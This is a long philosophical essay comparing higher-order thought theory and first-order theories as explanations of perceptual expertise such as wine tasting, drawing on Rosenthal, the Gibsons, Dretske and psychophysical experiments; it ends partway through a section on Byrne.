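# Perceptual learning and higher-order thought as rival explanations of expert experience

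## What changes when a novice becomes an expert

Perceptual expertise is the ability, gained through practice, to notice differences that untrained people miss. Radiologists see tumours in X-rays that look like a grey muddle to their patients, and wine tasters pick out flavours that casual drinkers never mention. In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) described a man who could tell by taste whether a glass of old Madeira came from the upper or lower half of the bottle, an example philosophers still use. James also described a buyer who could tell by feeling the flour in a barrel whether the wheat had grown in Iowa or Tennessee, and Julia Brace, a deaf-blind woman who reportedly sorted the clean linen of a Hartford asylum by smell.

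Two explanations of such skill compete. According to the first, practice changes perception itself, so the trained drinker has taste sensations he did not have before. According to the second, which comes from the higher-order thought theory of consciousness, he acquires new concepts that make him aware in finer detail of sensations he may have had all along.

James complained that psychologists had hardly noticed anything here to explain. At most they said that we attend more to what we are used to, which he thought true but too general. His own explanation began with association. A drinker has claret at one table and burgundy at another, and hears each called by its name. In time each flavour brings its name to mind, and because the names differ far more than the flavours, they "help to stretch these latter farther apart". James recognised the objection that naming may fix two flavours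 in the mind without making anyone feel a difference between them. He answered that some fresh snow had once looked odd to him, and that the oddness seemed to grow more distinct when he thought of the word "micaceous" for it. But he admitted he could not prove that people need a name to feel a difference in the first place.

Association did not explain every case either. An untrained person feels two compass points on the palm as separate only when they are about half an inch apart, but an hour or so of practice brings the distance below a quarter of an inch. The physiologist Alfred Volkmann and the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner practised on themselves and found that exercising the other fingers halved the distance at the tip of the little finger, which had had no chance to form associations. James explained this by memory. Someone who has just felt two points clearly keeps an image of the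 sensation, and this image helps him recognise fainter cases without the use of names. Under both of James's mechanisms, small differences come to affect us as large ones do, but neither settles whether the man with the Madeira has gained a new taste, a better awareness of an old one, or only a better way of answering.

### Taste, awareness and answers

A first-order state is a mental state about the world, such as tasting the wine or seeing the glass. If practice alters these states, the change is first-order. In that case, the drinker got the same taste from both halves of the bottle as a novice and now gets two different tastes.

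A higher-order thought (HOT) is a thought that one is in a certain mental state, such as the thought that one is tasting something rough. HOT theorists hold that a mental state is conscious because one has such a thought about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* says that the thought typically has the form "I am in mental state M" and is not normally conscious itself. Thoughts consist of concepts. As a working definition, a concept is a reusable component of thought. For example, someone who has the concept of tannin can think that one wine is tannic, deny that another is, and wonder whether a third is.

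Now suppose that the two halves always gave the drinker slightly different tastes, but that as a novice he was aware of each only as the taste of old Madeira. He learns to think of one taste as rougher than the other, and from then on he is aware of it as rougher. This change is higher-order, and the tastes themselves can stay the same.

Or he may have learned only how to answer. He may have worked out that his host always pours the lower half second, or he may always have had a faint hunch that he now is willing to share. Such changes in judgment, memory, labels or willingness to speak are response changes, and they require no change in the taste or in his awareness of it.

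In *Do Experts Really Perceive the World Differently from Non-Experts?*, the philosopher Kevin Connolly asks whether Cabernet Sauvignon tastes different to an expert or whether the expert makes a quick inference from the same taste. He first favoured the inference explanation but changed his mind because of the evidence. But the wine could taste different either because the expert's taste states have changed or because the expert's awareness of those states has changed.

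A forced choice would help to separate the two explanations. The experimenter makes the drinker say which half of the bottle a glass came from, even if he thinks he is guessing. If a novice does no better than chance, he probably has no first-order difference in taste, or none that can affect his choices. If he does better than chance while insisting that the glasses taste the same, he already has a first-order difference and lacks only awareness of it. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, cites a similar result from experiments reported by Diana Raffman, in which people judged two very similar colours to be identical but registered the difference when they had to match them. So the drinker could undergo a higher-order change, though the colour experiments do not show that training produces one. Practice might also sharpen his taste and his awareness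 together.

### Measuring the difference

The philosopher David Rosenthal, the main proponent of HOT theory, defines a mental quality as the property of a perceptual state that lets a person tell one stimulus property from others. The mental quality of red, for example, is whatever about seeing a ripe tomato lets a person pick it out from the green ones. A state can have such a quality without being conscious.

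A just noticeable difference, or JND, is the smallest physical difference between two stimuli that a person can detect. Because answers vary from trial to trial, experimenters set a threshold for how often the person must detect the difference, sometimes 50 per cent of trials and sometimes more. If a drinker can tell a wine with 10 grams of sugar per litre from one with 12, but not from one any closer in sugar content, his JND at that point is 2 grams per litre.

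If the drinker goes on from 12 grams to the next wine he can just tell apart, and then to the next, the steps build up a quality space, a map that places stimuli closer together or farther apart according to how well he can distinguish them. Rosenthal measures the distance in just noticeable differences (JNDs). If the drinker's JND were 2 grams all along the scale, wines of 10 and 20 grams would lie five steps apart. Training that halved his JND would stretch the map, putting them ten steps apart. Measuring a whole space this way would take far too long, so researchers usually build their maps from judgments about which samples are most alike. Rosenthal distrusts those judgments when people make them about their own experiences, and he treats JNDs as the theoretical foundation.

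Rosenthal then argues that two stimuli a person can tell apart must produce different mental qualities, so the map of the wines is also a map of the drinker's taste qualities. Someone might object that discrimination without awareness relies on processing too low-level to count as mental. Rosenthal replies that such processing could then explain conscious discrimination just as well, which would leave conscious qualities with no explanatory role. The link he draws between discrimination and mental qualities allows a stretched map to count as evidence of a first-order change.

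A JND also depends on how readily a person says "different", and that readiness can shift by itself. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is a measure from signal detection theory that separates the two. It is the distance between the average internal responses to two stimuli, divided by the spread of those responses:

d′ = (mean response to lower half − mean response to upper half) / spread

Researchers cannot observe the internal responses, so they estimate d′ from the answers, as z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the drinker says "lower" to 84 per cent of the lower-half glasses (hits) and 16 per cent of the upper-half ones (false alarms). The z-values are about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. If he becomes readier to say "lower" while his internal responses stay the same, the figures might rise to 93 and 31 per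 cent. He now catches more of the lower-half glasses, but the z-values are about 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is still about 2.

In real training, d′ often rises. In *Visual discrimination training increases the speed stimulus processing*, people learned to discriminate Kanji, the Chinese characters used in written Japanese, and their mean d′ rose from 1.03 to 2.13. A shift in readiness to answer can't by itself explain such a gain, but some other response changes could. For example, a taster who compares two glasses in turn would also have a higher d′ if they remembered the first glass better.

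Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. Suppose two tasters each get 75 glasses out of 100 right. The first feels confident about 70 of the 75 right answers and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The second feels confident about 60 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, which is 80 per cent of each. The two discriminate equally well, but only the first taster's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If training improved metacognitive sensitivity without changing d′, a higher-order change would be a natural explanation, though the taster might also have learned from feedback which wines people tend to get wrong.

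The line between a higher-order change and a response change is open to dispute. Rosenthal argues, against the natural assumption, that a shift in readiness to report can change experience. Someone with a laxer standard takes himself to perceive on more occasions, and for Rosenthal, a perception's being conscious consists only in taking oneself to perceive. If he is right, a drinker who begins to trust his hunches may be conscious of more than he was before. The clear case of a response change is then a drinker who speaks up because there is money on the answer, while the wine seems the same to him as before.

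### What counts as perceptual learning

Psychologists call improvements of this sort perceptual learning. Eleanor Gibson, an American psychologist who did much to found the field, defined it in 1963 as a "relatively permanent and consistent change in the perception of a stimulus array" that follows practice or experience with that array. In the notes to their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Perceptual Learning* (2017), Connolly and his fellow philosopher Adrienne Prettyman point out that Gibson's own examples also cover new stimuli that resemble the old ones. Someone who has learned to read X-rays, for example, can also read those of new patients.

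Goldstone's review *Perceptual Learning* (1998), which organised the field around mechanisms such as attentional weighting, differentiation and unitization, added the conditions that the changes improve an organism's ability to respond to its environment and that the environment causes them. The improvement need not hold for every task. Experience with spoken words makes people worse at judging whether they heard noise alone or noise mixed with speech. Goldstone still counts this as perceptual learning because the same experience probably helps them make out speech in noisy places, which is what they usually need to do.

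The definitions exclude several neighbouring changes.

- **Adaptation** wears off. After a minute of watching a waterfall, a person sees nearby rocks as moving, for perhaps fifteen to thirty seconds.
- **Maturation** does not depend on what the environment supplies. Much of an infant's early perception of objects and depth seems to be of this kind. A cataract operation or a brain lesion can also alter perception for good, but neither is a way of learning.
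- **Belief change** can leave perception as it was. A concertgoer who finds out that the movement is a scherzo may hear exactly what she heard before.
- **Change of aesthetic taste** is a change in liking. Connolly and Prettyman imagine a contrarian who goes off his favourite beer because everyone else has started to drink it, though its flavour is the same to him.

Liking and perceiving can still change together. In *Perceptual Learning* (2023), the philosopher Zoe Jenkin describes a coffee drinker who used to enjoy every cup, learns to taste the difference between good and poor beans, and comes to dislike the poor ones. In this case, the new dislike results from the perceptual learning but is not part of it.

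Researchers agree less about what has to change in perception. Many psychologists define perceptual learning in terms of improved performance. Lu and Dosher (2022) do so in *Current directions in visual perceptual learning*, and Connolly and Prettyman read Goldstone's more recent work in the same way. According to the entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, perceptual learning consists of changes to the structure and function of perceptual systems, although experimenters usually track it through performance.

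Connolly and Prettyman have each argued that experience must change too, so that what it is like to taste the wine is different. In his online essay Connolly combines two kinds of evidence. People in many times and places have reported that things look or sound different after training, and brain scans show changes at early stages of processing. For instance, after people practised detecting a faint pattern tilted at 45 degrees, their primary visual cortex responded more strongly to that pattern but not to others. He grants that the reports are anecdotal and that the scans reveal nothing about experience, but he relies on the two together. They make a good case against the view that experts merely draw quick inferences. They do less to settle whether the change is first-order or higher-order, because a person whose awareness had become finer would also report that the wine tastes different,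 and such reports need not describe a change in early visual processing.

The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff holds that perceptual learning sometimes consists in acquiring new perceptual facts, such as which features matter most for sorting things into kinds. Jenkin has the most permissive view, counting lasting changes to the content, format or feel of perception, or to its links to action, as perceptual learning.

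These views disagree about a drinker who gets better at telling the halves of the bottle apart but swears that they still taste the same. He has learned if the test is performance, but not if it is a change in experience. For Chudnoff, the answer could depend on whether the drinker's perception now picks out a feature such as roughness as the one that matters. Jenkin would count him if the improvement lies in his perceptual system or in its links to action. Performance alone seems too generous a test, since it would also count a drinker who had only worked out his host's pouring habits. Requiring a change in experience creates a different problem. If HOT theory is true, what an experience is like depends on how one is aware of it, so a purely higher-order change would count as perceptual learning and a gain in unconscious discrimination would not. The permissive definition avoids prejudging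 the matter but is less informative, because calling a case perceptual learning no longer settles what changed. Jenkin accepts this and says that the question has to be asked separately for each experiment.

How training changes an expert matters for theories of consciousness. Critics of higher-order thought (HOT) theory ask how merely thinking that one is in a state could give that state a feel. Rosenthal replies that wine tasters' new concepts change what the wine is like for them. If only their awareness has changed, the tasters are good evidence that higher-order thoughts shape experience. First-order theorists hold that a perceptual state can be conscious through its role in guiding thought and action, without any thought about the state itself. They can explain the same tasters if training has altered the tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order theories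 adds on their behalf that a concept such as "oaky" applies to the wine, not to the drinker's experience of it. If the tasters have learned only to give better answers, they are not evidence for either theory.

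## The higher-order account: new concepts make awareness finer

David Rosenthal explains a conscious taste with two theories, one about the quality of the taste and one about what makes it conscious. He uses wine experts to argue for the second.

### What the quality does and what the thought does

In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2023) argues that people can discriminate stimuli without awareness. He cites experiments in which people guessed the colours of masked stimuli with more than 80 per cent accuracy while reporting that they had not seen them, and concludes that these people had mental colour qualities that were not conscious. Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, denies that there are mental qualities as Rosenthal conceives of them.

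If qualities can occur unconsciously, something else has to make them conscious. Rosenthal begins with the common-sense observation that a state is not conscious if the person is in no way aware of being in it. So a conscious taste requires some awareness of tasting. In "Explaining Consciousness" (2002; abridged in Frankish's *Consciousness*, 2005), Rosenthal rejects the idea that this awareness is an inner sense by which we perceive our own sensations, because perceiving always involves qualities. Someone looking at a tomato would be aware of its redness and of the quality of seeing it, but there would also have to be another quality belonging to the inner sense, and nobody ever finds one. Rosenthal concludes that we are aware of our sensations by having thoughts about them. According to his 2026 encyclopedia entry, thoughts also have the advantage that they can specify in very fine detail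 how a person is aware of a sensation.

A thought about a taste makes the taste conscious only if it meets three conditions. First, the drinker must actually be having the thought, because a tendency to think about something does not make him aware of it. Second, he must think that he has the taste, not just wonder whether he does. Third, the thought must not rest on an inference he is aware of making. If he reads on the label that the wine is bitter and concludes that he must be having a bitter sensation, he has a thought about his own state, but it does not make the bitterness conscious.

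Rosenthal finds support for higher-order thoughts in what people can report. We can report conscious states, but not unconscious ones, without having to infer that we are in them. A sincere report expresses a thought with the same content, so someone who sincerely reports a sour taste has the thought that he is tasting something sour. The argument is less persuasive for tastes that nobody reports, since the drinker might form the thought only when asked.

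Since higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious, an expert does not have to reflect on his sensations as he drinks. If he stops to concentrate on the taste, he has a further thought about the higher-order thought, which makes that thought conscious. Rosenthal uses the word "introspection" only for cases like this.

Because the thought and the quality are separate states, they could fail to match. The philosophers Karen Neander and Joseph Levine imagined someone with a red quality and a thought that she is seeing green, and argued that HOT theorists have no good account of what her experience would be like. Rosenthal answers that the thought determines what the experience is like, so she would sincerely report seeing green. He thinks the quality determines how she processes the stimulus, so in tests of her unconscious reactions she would respond as people do to red.

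Rosenthal thinks this has happened in the laboratory. The psychologist John Grimes changed pictures while viewers' eyes were jumping from one point to another, when almost no signal from the retina reaches the visual cortex. In one picture a prominent central feature changed from green to red, and 18 per cent of viewers missed it. Rosenthal infers that their visual systems registered red while they were still aware of seeing green. But a viewer who misses a change may only have failed to compare the new colour with the old one. Rosenthal considers this implausible. He cites a replication he worked on with Francis Fallon and colleagues as showing that viewers who missed a change often remained aware of the old content.

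Berger and Brown explain in *Rosenthal's Representationalism* that, on this account, a person who thinks "I see crimson" has a different experience from one who thinks only "I see red". Two people with the same higher-order thoughts have the same experience, whatever their first-order states. This has two odd consequences for wine tasting. If a drinker's taste states became finer but his thoughts did not, the wine would taste the same to him. And if he learned to think of himself as tasting cedar, he could experience cedar even if nothing in his taste states corresponded to it. This would not help him tell the wines apart, though, so a blind tasting could reveal the mismatch.

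### Awareness by comparison

Nobody has a separate concept for every shade or flavour they can distinguish. Philosophers have used this fact against theories that give concepts a large role in experience. Berger and Rosenthal reply in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts* (2025) that we can pick out the shades with comparative concepts, as Rosenthal also argued in his book *Consciousness and Mind* (2005). We can think of a red as brighter than another, closer to orange, or near the colour of some familiar object, and combine such comparisons to single out a shade we have no name for.

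Comparisons of this kind also locate a quality in the quality space. A drinker who has just tried wines with 10, 12 and 14 grams of sugar per litre can think of the middle one as sweeter than the first and less sweet than the last. He has no word for exactly that sweetness, but he is aware of it by its position. Rosenthal points out that people ordinarily describe experiences this way, by saying which other experiences they resemble.

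So a HOT theorist can explain experts' finer awareness without appealing to a larger vocabulary. An expert who remembers hundreds of wines can use them as points of comparison to place a new taste without naming it. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes the effect of concepts harder to separate from that of practice, because the expert acquired those points of comparison by tasting wine.

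Comparative concepts may also help with a difficulty that Frankish raises. If what an experience is like depends on the concepts we apply to it, we should be able to describe it fully by putting those concepts into words. Yet experience seems richer than anything we can say about it. A HOT theorist could answer that many comparative thoughts depend on a sample. Someone who has just tasted the sample can think "sharper than that one" and mean something definite, but the words convey very little to a listener who has not tasted it.

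Rosenthal's best example is colour. People may be unable to tell two very similar hues apart when they see one after the other, though they can do so easily when they see both together. On his account, a person is aware of each hue through its relations to others. When she sees both, she can think of one as slightly redder than the other. She has less to compare a hue with when she sees it alone, so her thought places it in a broader region of the quality space that also includes the other hue.

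First-order theorists can explain the same contrast. To compare hues seen in succession, a person has to remember the first, and her memory may be less exact than her perception was. When two patches touch, a difference in colour also produces a visible border, which she might notice without being precisely aware of either hue. The contrast fits Rosenthal's account of comparative awareness but gives little reason to prefer it.

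Rosenthal does not attribute every effect of comparison to awareness. Identical red squares can look different against different colours. He thinks this effect very likely arises before awareness, perhaps largely in the retina, so the higher-order thoughts merely reflect a difference already present in the qualities.

### The wine-tasting argument

Rosenthal wants to show that having a thought can affect what an experience is like. People cannot check whether a higher-order thought accompanies each of their conscious sensations, since these thoughts are mostly unconscious. So he looks for cases in which people become able to have new thoughts about their sensations, and asks whether their experience changes as well. In the 2002 essay he says that new concepts for the taste and smell of wine typically make us conscious of "more fine-grained differences among the qualities of our sensory states",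 and that new concepts for music and art do the same.

1. When a drinker learns new concepts for the taste and smell of wine, he typically becomes conscious of finer differences among his sensations.
2. Either the concepts give his sensory states qualities that they lacked before, or they make him conscious of qualities that those states already had.
3. Concepts are abilities to think certain things, and a new ability to think would not change the sensations that the same wine produces.
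4. So the concepts make him conscious of qualities he already had.
5. The new concepts are concepts of those very qualities, and they make a difference by letting him have thoughts about them.
6. The only plausible explanation is that a quality's being conscious consists in his having a higher-order thought about it.

Rosenthal remarks that the new concepts "appear to generate new conscious sensory qualities", which can be read in two ways. On the creation reading, claret and burgundy gave the novice the same taste until his new concepts produced a second one. On the revelation reading, the wines gave him two different tastes from the start, and the concepts made him aware of the difference. Rosenthal calls the creation reading "highly implausible" and adopts the revelation reading.

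Rosenthal then extends the argument from fine distinctions to all sensations. If a person hears an oboe but has no concept of its sound, her experience could only be like hearing some woodwind or other. Without the concept of a woodwind, it would be more generic still, and without even the concept of a sound, it would be like having some indiscriminate sensation. If she also lost the thought that she was having a sensation, he suggests, there would be nothing it was like for her to have it.

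The philosopher Barry Smith also believes that tasters can discover something that was there all along. In *The Nature of Sensory Experience*, he proposes that our experience can have properties that we at first fail to recognise. But Smith places these properties within the experience itself, whereas Rosenthal holds that a quality we are wholly unaware of is not conscious. A person could therefore accept the revelation reading without accepting HOT theory.

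The argument is weakest where it moves from concepts to sensations. Rosenthal may be right that merely thinking would not change how wine tastes, but tasters also drink a great deal of wine while they learn the concepts, and the drinking alone could change their taste states. Neither of Rosenthal's two options covers this possibility, because in both the concepts cause the change. To find out what the concepts contribute, someone would have to teach them to one group of drinkers and give another group the same wines without teaching the concepts.

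Rosenthal's own theory of qualities leaves room for practice to have this effect. He accepts that a person's ability to discriminate varies over time and that their mental qualities vary with it. Berger and Brown add that a quality space must be partly inborn but that learning could adjust it. Rosenthal has also become more open to the idea that thought influences perception. Berger and Rosenthal say that thoughts might alter the perception of simple properties such as sharpness, though they expect this to be rare and regard the question as unsettled. They cite an experiment by Rossel and colleagues (2022) in which people who expected to see an object judged a blurred picture of it to be sharper than it was.

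First-order theorists object to step 5 that a concept such as "oaky" applies to the wine rather than to the taster's sensation. Rosenthal replies in a note to the 2002 essay that in these cases we also focus introspectively on what distinguishes our sensations, which requires concepts of the sensations. That is true of a taster who deliberately examines his own experience. It is less clear that a taster focuses on his sensations whenever he notices that a wine is tannic, and the argument is supposed to explain ordinary conscious tasting too.

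The oboe case requires a further assumption. Even if each lost concept makes the experience more generic, it does not follow that losing the last one ends the experience. A photograph that gradually loses all its detail becomes a uniform grey, but it is still a photograph. Rosenthal needs an independent reason to think that no experience remains after the final step. The wine-tasting case does not provide one, because even the novice was conscious of tasting something.

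### Differences that people register without noticing

The revelation reading is true only if novices have sensory differences they are unaware of. Rosenthal relies on two experiments to show that such differences exist.

In the hue-matching study by the philosopher Diana Raffman (2011), people saw pairs of adjacent colour patches that were either identical or differed too slightly for them to notice consciously. Every difference was towards a longer wavelength, so the colours shifted in one direction over the series. Each time a viewer judged two patches to be the same, a disc appeared, and the viewer adjusted its hue to match them. The disc settings "progressed more or less systematically with the wavelengths of the patches".

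How strongly this supports Rosenthal depends on the size of the steps. Small differences add up, so the first and last pairs in a long series may be visibly different, and the disc would drift even if viewers registered only what they consciously saw. The evidence for unconscious discrimination therefore has to come from shifts between one pair and the next. The disc's starting colour also matters, and Rosenthal says it matched one of the patches at random. If that patch was always in the pair on view, the settings would follow the wavelengths even if the viewer barely touched the control.

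Arnaud Beauny and colleagues (2020) showed people complex images for less than a thousandth of a second. They measured the point at which people go from being able to tell that something has appeared to being able to tell what it is. Just below that point, people said they could not identify the image, but they did well above chance when they had to choose between possible answers. Rosenthal infers that they had identified the images unconsciously. Since identifying something requires distinguishing it from other things, he counts this as another case in which unconscious discrimination is finer than conscious discrimination.

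A sceptic can explain both results as response effects. People may say "same" or "I can't tell" because they are cautious, although they have a faint conscious impression that would help them if they had to guess. Suppose that a pair of slightly different patches produces an internal signal that is on average 1 unit stronger than the signal from an identical pair. Both signals vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A cautious viewer says "different" only when the signal is at least 2 units above the average for identical pairs, so she will say "same" for about 84 per cent of the different pairs. But if she sees one pair of each kind and has to pick the pair whose patches differ, she will be right about 76 per cent of the time. The same signal produces both results, and it need not be unconscious.

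Rosenthal grants that people are conservative in their judgments, but he treats this as a technical complication in measuring just noticeable differences. A stronger reply follows from his view that being conscious of a difference consists in taking oneself to perceive it. On this view, a viewer who sincerely takes the patches to be the same is not conscious of the difference, however cautious she is. This reply works well for a HOT theorist, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a faint experience can be conscious even if the person has drawn no conclusion from it.

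Matching and forced-choice results on their own are compatible with either view, but confidence ratings could help settle the dispute. A viewer who guesses from a faint impression should tend to be more confident when the impression is stronger, and therefore when she is right. If she guessed well above chance but was no more confident when right than when wrong, the sceptic's explanation would look much weaker.

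Rosenthal cites an experiment by Liam Norman and colleagues (2014) to show that unconscious processing can involve mental qualities. In the experiment, a colour that people did not consciously see affected their response to a colour they did see, and the effect depended on whether the two matched in surface colour. Rosenthal argues that the unseen stimulus must have produced a colour quality, because the conscious state it affected matched it in just that respect.

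If Rosenthal is right about all these experiments, they would show that people register differences they do not notice, which new concepts could then reveal. But on the revelation reading, a concept can make a taster aware only of differences he already registers. So concepts alone could not take a novice from chance to success in a forced-choice test.

### Concepts within perception

Rosenthal thinks a taste can have its quality without any concepts, and he uses concepts to explain how we are conscious of it. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro, who also defends higher-order thoughts, gives concepts a larger role. In *The Consciousness Paradox* (2012), he combines HOT theory with conceptualism, the view that a person's concepts can fully specify the content of any perceptual experience they have. On this view, a novice with no concept that separates two wines, not even a comparative one, could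 not consciously taste the difference between them.

Gennaro also ties the higher-order thought more closely to its object than Rosenthal, who treats the thought as a separate state. On Gennaro's "wide intrinsicality view", as Berger and Brown explain it, the content of the thought includes the first-order state itself. The drinker who thinks he is tasting cedar when his taste states don't register any would then have no conscious taste of cedar, because the thought would have no such state to include. So for Gennaro a new concept can refine a taster's experience only if his taste states register the quality it describes, while for Rosenthal it could in principle change what the wine is like for him even if they don't.

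Berger and Rosenthal have since argued that concepts play a role in perception that does not depend on higher-order thoughts. They distinguish low-level properties, such as colours, shapes, sounds and odours, from high-level properties, such as being a dog or a moving train. We perceive low-level properties through mental qualities alone. To see a dog as a dog, we need the mental qualities that correspond to its colour, shape and size, and a concept of the same sort we use in thinking about dogs. The concept need not involve language, and they think that infants and some animals may have concepts too.

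The two factors work together through what Berger and Rosenthal call quasi-inference. A person who has a suitable round, red visual quality tends to see a tomato, much as someone who accepts a premise tends to accept what follows from it. The step is not a true inference, because the quality has no conceptual content. The qualities also help explain why perception is so resistant to what we know. A pile of laundry can keep looking like a horse to someone who knows there is no horse in the room, because the same shapes keep prompting the same concept.

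As evidence for the division, Berger and Rosenthal cite a 1986 study by Arend and Reeves of colour constancy, our ability to judge a surface's colour correctly under different lighting. People were faster and more accurate when asked about the colour of a piece of paper than when asked about the colour on its own. We would expect this if seeing a colour as belonging to an object involves more than the colour quality. But the two questions also required different judgments about the same scene, so the result does not show that the additional element is a concept, or that it is part of perception.

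Berger and Rosenthal's division implies that expertise comes in at least two kinds, though they do not discuss experts. Sweetness and acidity are low-level properties. A taster who becomes able to distinguish two degrees of acidity that once produced the same quality must have acquired new qualities, but he needs no new concept. Being a burgundy is a high-level property, and tasting a wine as a burgundy requires some concept of burgundy. Likewise, a radiologist needs a concept of a tumour to see a patch on an X-ray as one. She may have learned only to move from a certain pattern of greys to that concept, in which case she should be no better than her patients at telling plain shades of grey apart.

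This creates a problem for the wine-tasting argument. Rosenthal's two options in 2002 were that concepts create new sensory qualities or that they make us aware of old ones. On the 2025 account, concepts can also become part of a perception of the wine. A drinker who learns what burgundy is may begin to taste the wine as burgundy, and this perception is about the wine, not about his own mind. Rosenthal can still say that the perception is conscious only if the drinker has a higher-order thought about it. But the new concept has already changed how the drinker perceives the wine before any such thought occurs. So when learning concepts changes a taster's experience, we can no longer conclude that it does so by changing his awareness of his own states.

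## The first-order account: practice changes perception itself

On the first-order account, years of drinking wine have changed the trained drinker's taste states, and he needs no new thoughts about his own mind for the wine to taste different. The account combines a claim about learning, which psychologists can test, with a claim about consciousness, which is much harder to test.

### Enrichment or differentiation

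In 1955 the American psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson asked what a learner gains from practice. Walent (1963), in *The effect of exposure conditions on the perceptual learning of a discrimination*, quotes their question: "Is perception a creative process or is it a discriminative process?" On an enrichment theory, the senses provide rather little information, and the learner adds to it from past experience. William James's example of claret and burgundy fits this theory, because each flavour acquires a name and the names make the flavours more distinct. The Gibsons thought the senses already provide more information than a novice uses, and that with practice the learner starts to respond to differences that were in the stimulus all along.

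Walent treats the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb as the leading enrichment theorist of the period. Hebb proposed in 1949 that repeated stimulation binds neurons into "cell assemblies", and that people slowly build even simple percepts from these assemblies. He was impressed by reports of cataract patients who gained their sight and then needed long training to recognise simple shapes. Hebb and the Gibsons agreed that experience changes perception, and neither side said that learners become more aware of their own sensations, so their dispute is between two first-order accounts.

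The Gibsons tested their view with scribbles. They showed people a coiled scribble for about five seconds, then showed them a deck of cards, each for about three seconds, and asked which cards matched it exactly. Seventeen of the cards showed close variants, which differed from the target in the number of coils, the amount of stretching, or the direction of the coil. Twelve more showed quite different drawings. Nobody told the participants whether they were right. If they made mistakes, they saw the target and went through the deck again.

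On the first run, the 12 adults mistook an average of 3.0 of the 17 variants for the target. Ten children aged eight and a half to eleven mistook an average of 7.9, and ten children aged six to eight mistook 13.4. The adults needed an average of 3.1 runs to reach a perfect score, and the older children needed 4.7. The younger children as a group had not reached a perfect score when the experiment ended.

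The Gibsons concluded that people had learned to perceive the scribbles more exactly. Without names or correction, the learners had little to associate with each scribble, so enrichment seemed a poor explanation. But the task also depended on memory, because the target was out of sight while people judged the cards. An adult might have seen from the start that one scribble had three coils and another four, and learned only that the number of coils was worth remembering, which would be a response change.

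The gap between adults and children raises a similar question. In *On the acquisition of pattern encoding skills*, Diamond separates changes in children's perception from "metaperceptual" advances, which concern what children know about perceiving. Children in that research improved greatly at matching and classifying patterns between ages six and twelve, and kept improving into adulthood. Diamond attributes part of the improvement after age ten to perception itself. This supports the Gibsons' explanation of why adults did better than children, but it does not show what changed in an adult over three runs through a deck of cards.

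Eleanor Gibson had already tried to separate perception from responses in an experiment published in 1941. Spelke (2023), in *Eleanor Jack Gibson*, describes how people learned a name for each of a set of drawn shapes and then had to name the same shapes when they appeared among similar new ones. At first people also used the names for the similar shapes. Over time they stopped doing so, with or without feedback, and they kept the shapes apart even when they had to learn new names for them. Spelke infers that their perception of the shapes had changed. The result rules out a habit of giving a particular answer to each shape, but a better memory of the shapes would also have let people tell them apart under new names.

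A later study shows what a change in response alone might look like. Gibson took untrained Air Force recruits to open fields at Cornell University and asked them to estimate distances in yards. Their estimates were poor at first but improved with feedback. When they only had to compare distances, they were accurate from the beginning, and feedback made no difference. The natural explanation is that the recruits could already see which of two objects was farther away and learned to convert what they saw into yards.

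Experimenters can leave names out altogether when they work with animals. In 1956 Gibson and her colleague Richard Walk reported that rats raised with shapes in their cages later learned to discriminate shapes faster than other rats. According to Walent, later experiments suggested that the shapes helped only if they were present both before and during the training, and only if they were cut-outs rather than patterns painted on a background. The experimenters guessed that a cut-out attracts the rat's attention because it stands apart from its surroundings. These results make it plausible that exposure alone can sometimes improve discrimination, but they don't show whether anything looked different to the rats.

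Eleanor Gibson was not trying to settle that question. Adolph and Kretch write in *Learning to Perceive or Perceiving to Learn?* that she thought psychologists should explain perception in terms of what animals do and should not let facts about the nervous system drive their research. She later decided that she had put too much weight on static displays and turned to studying how infants learn what they can do with the things around them.

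Gibson's theory sounds a little like Rosenthal's, since both say that a learner discovers a difference that was already there. Gibson places that difference in the wine and says the novice's perception misses it, whereas Rosenthal, at least in the wine-tasting argument, places it in the novice's sensations.

### From changed perception to changed experience

To get from the Gibsons' claim about learning to a claim about experience, a first-order theorist needs some further premises:

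1. Practice changes a person's perceptual states.
2. What an experience is like depends on what the person's perceptual states make them aware of.
3. A perceptual state can be conscious without the person having any thought about it.
4. So practice can change what an experience is like even if the person has no new thought about their own mind.

The Gibsons argued that practice changes perception itself, and most psychologists now accept this in some form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perceptual learning cites the neuroscientist Manfred Fahle, who recalls that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s tended to regard improvements in discrimination as cognitive. They changed their minds in the 1990s, when studies found that learning alters the adult brain's primary sensory areas far more than expected.

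Connolly (2018) suggests why the brain might work this way. A novice may have to think about a wine's features and infer that it is a Cabernet Sauvignon. If perception takes over this task, the expert can recognise the wine at once and think about the vineyard instead. But a practised inference can also be fast, so fast recognition is weak evidence that perception has changed. Measurements of sensitivity and early sensory processing are better evidence.

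First-order theorists can take their premises about consciousness from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that conscious experiences are "states that we are conscious with, not states we are conscious of". On his view, when someone sees a barn, her experience is conscious because it makes her aware of the barn, and she need not be aware of the experience. Michael Tye, in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), also explains what an experience is like by what it represents, but adds that the information must be in a position to affect what the person believes and wants. On either theory, a taste state that carries finer information about the wine can give the drinker a finer experience.

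The conclusion is only that practice can have this effect. A change in the brain's sensory areas might make processing faster or more reliable without altering what the drinker is aware of. So evidence for the premise about practice supports the conclusion only if the states that practice changes are the ones that matter for experience.

### Byrne's route from Rosenthal to Dretske

Alex Byrne argues that Rosenthal's best ideas lead to Dretske's theory. He first argues that there are no mental qualities. On Rosenthal's theory, anyone who consciously sees a tomato has a thought about the red quality of her own visual state, so mental qualities must be easy to notice. Byrne thinks that if they were, we would have words for them. Rosenthal says we do, because "red" has two meanings, one for tomatoes and one for experiences.

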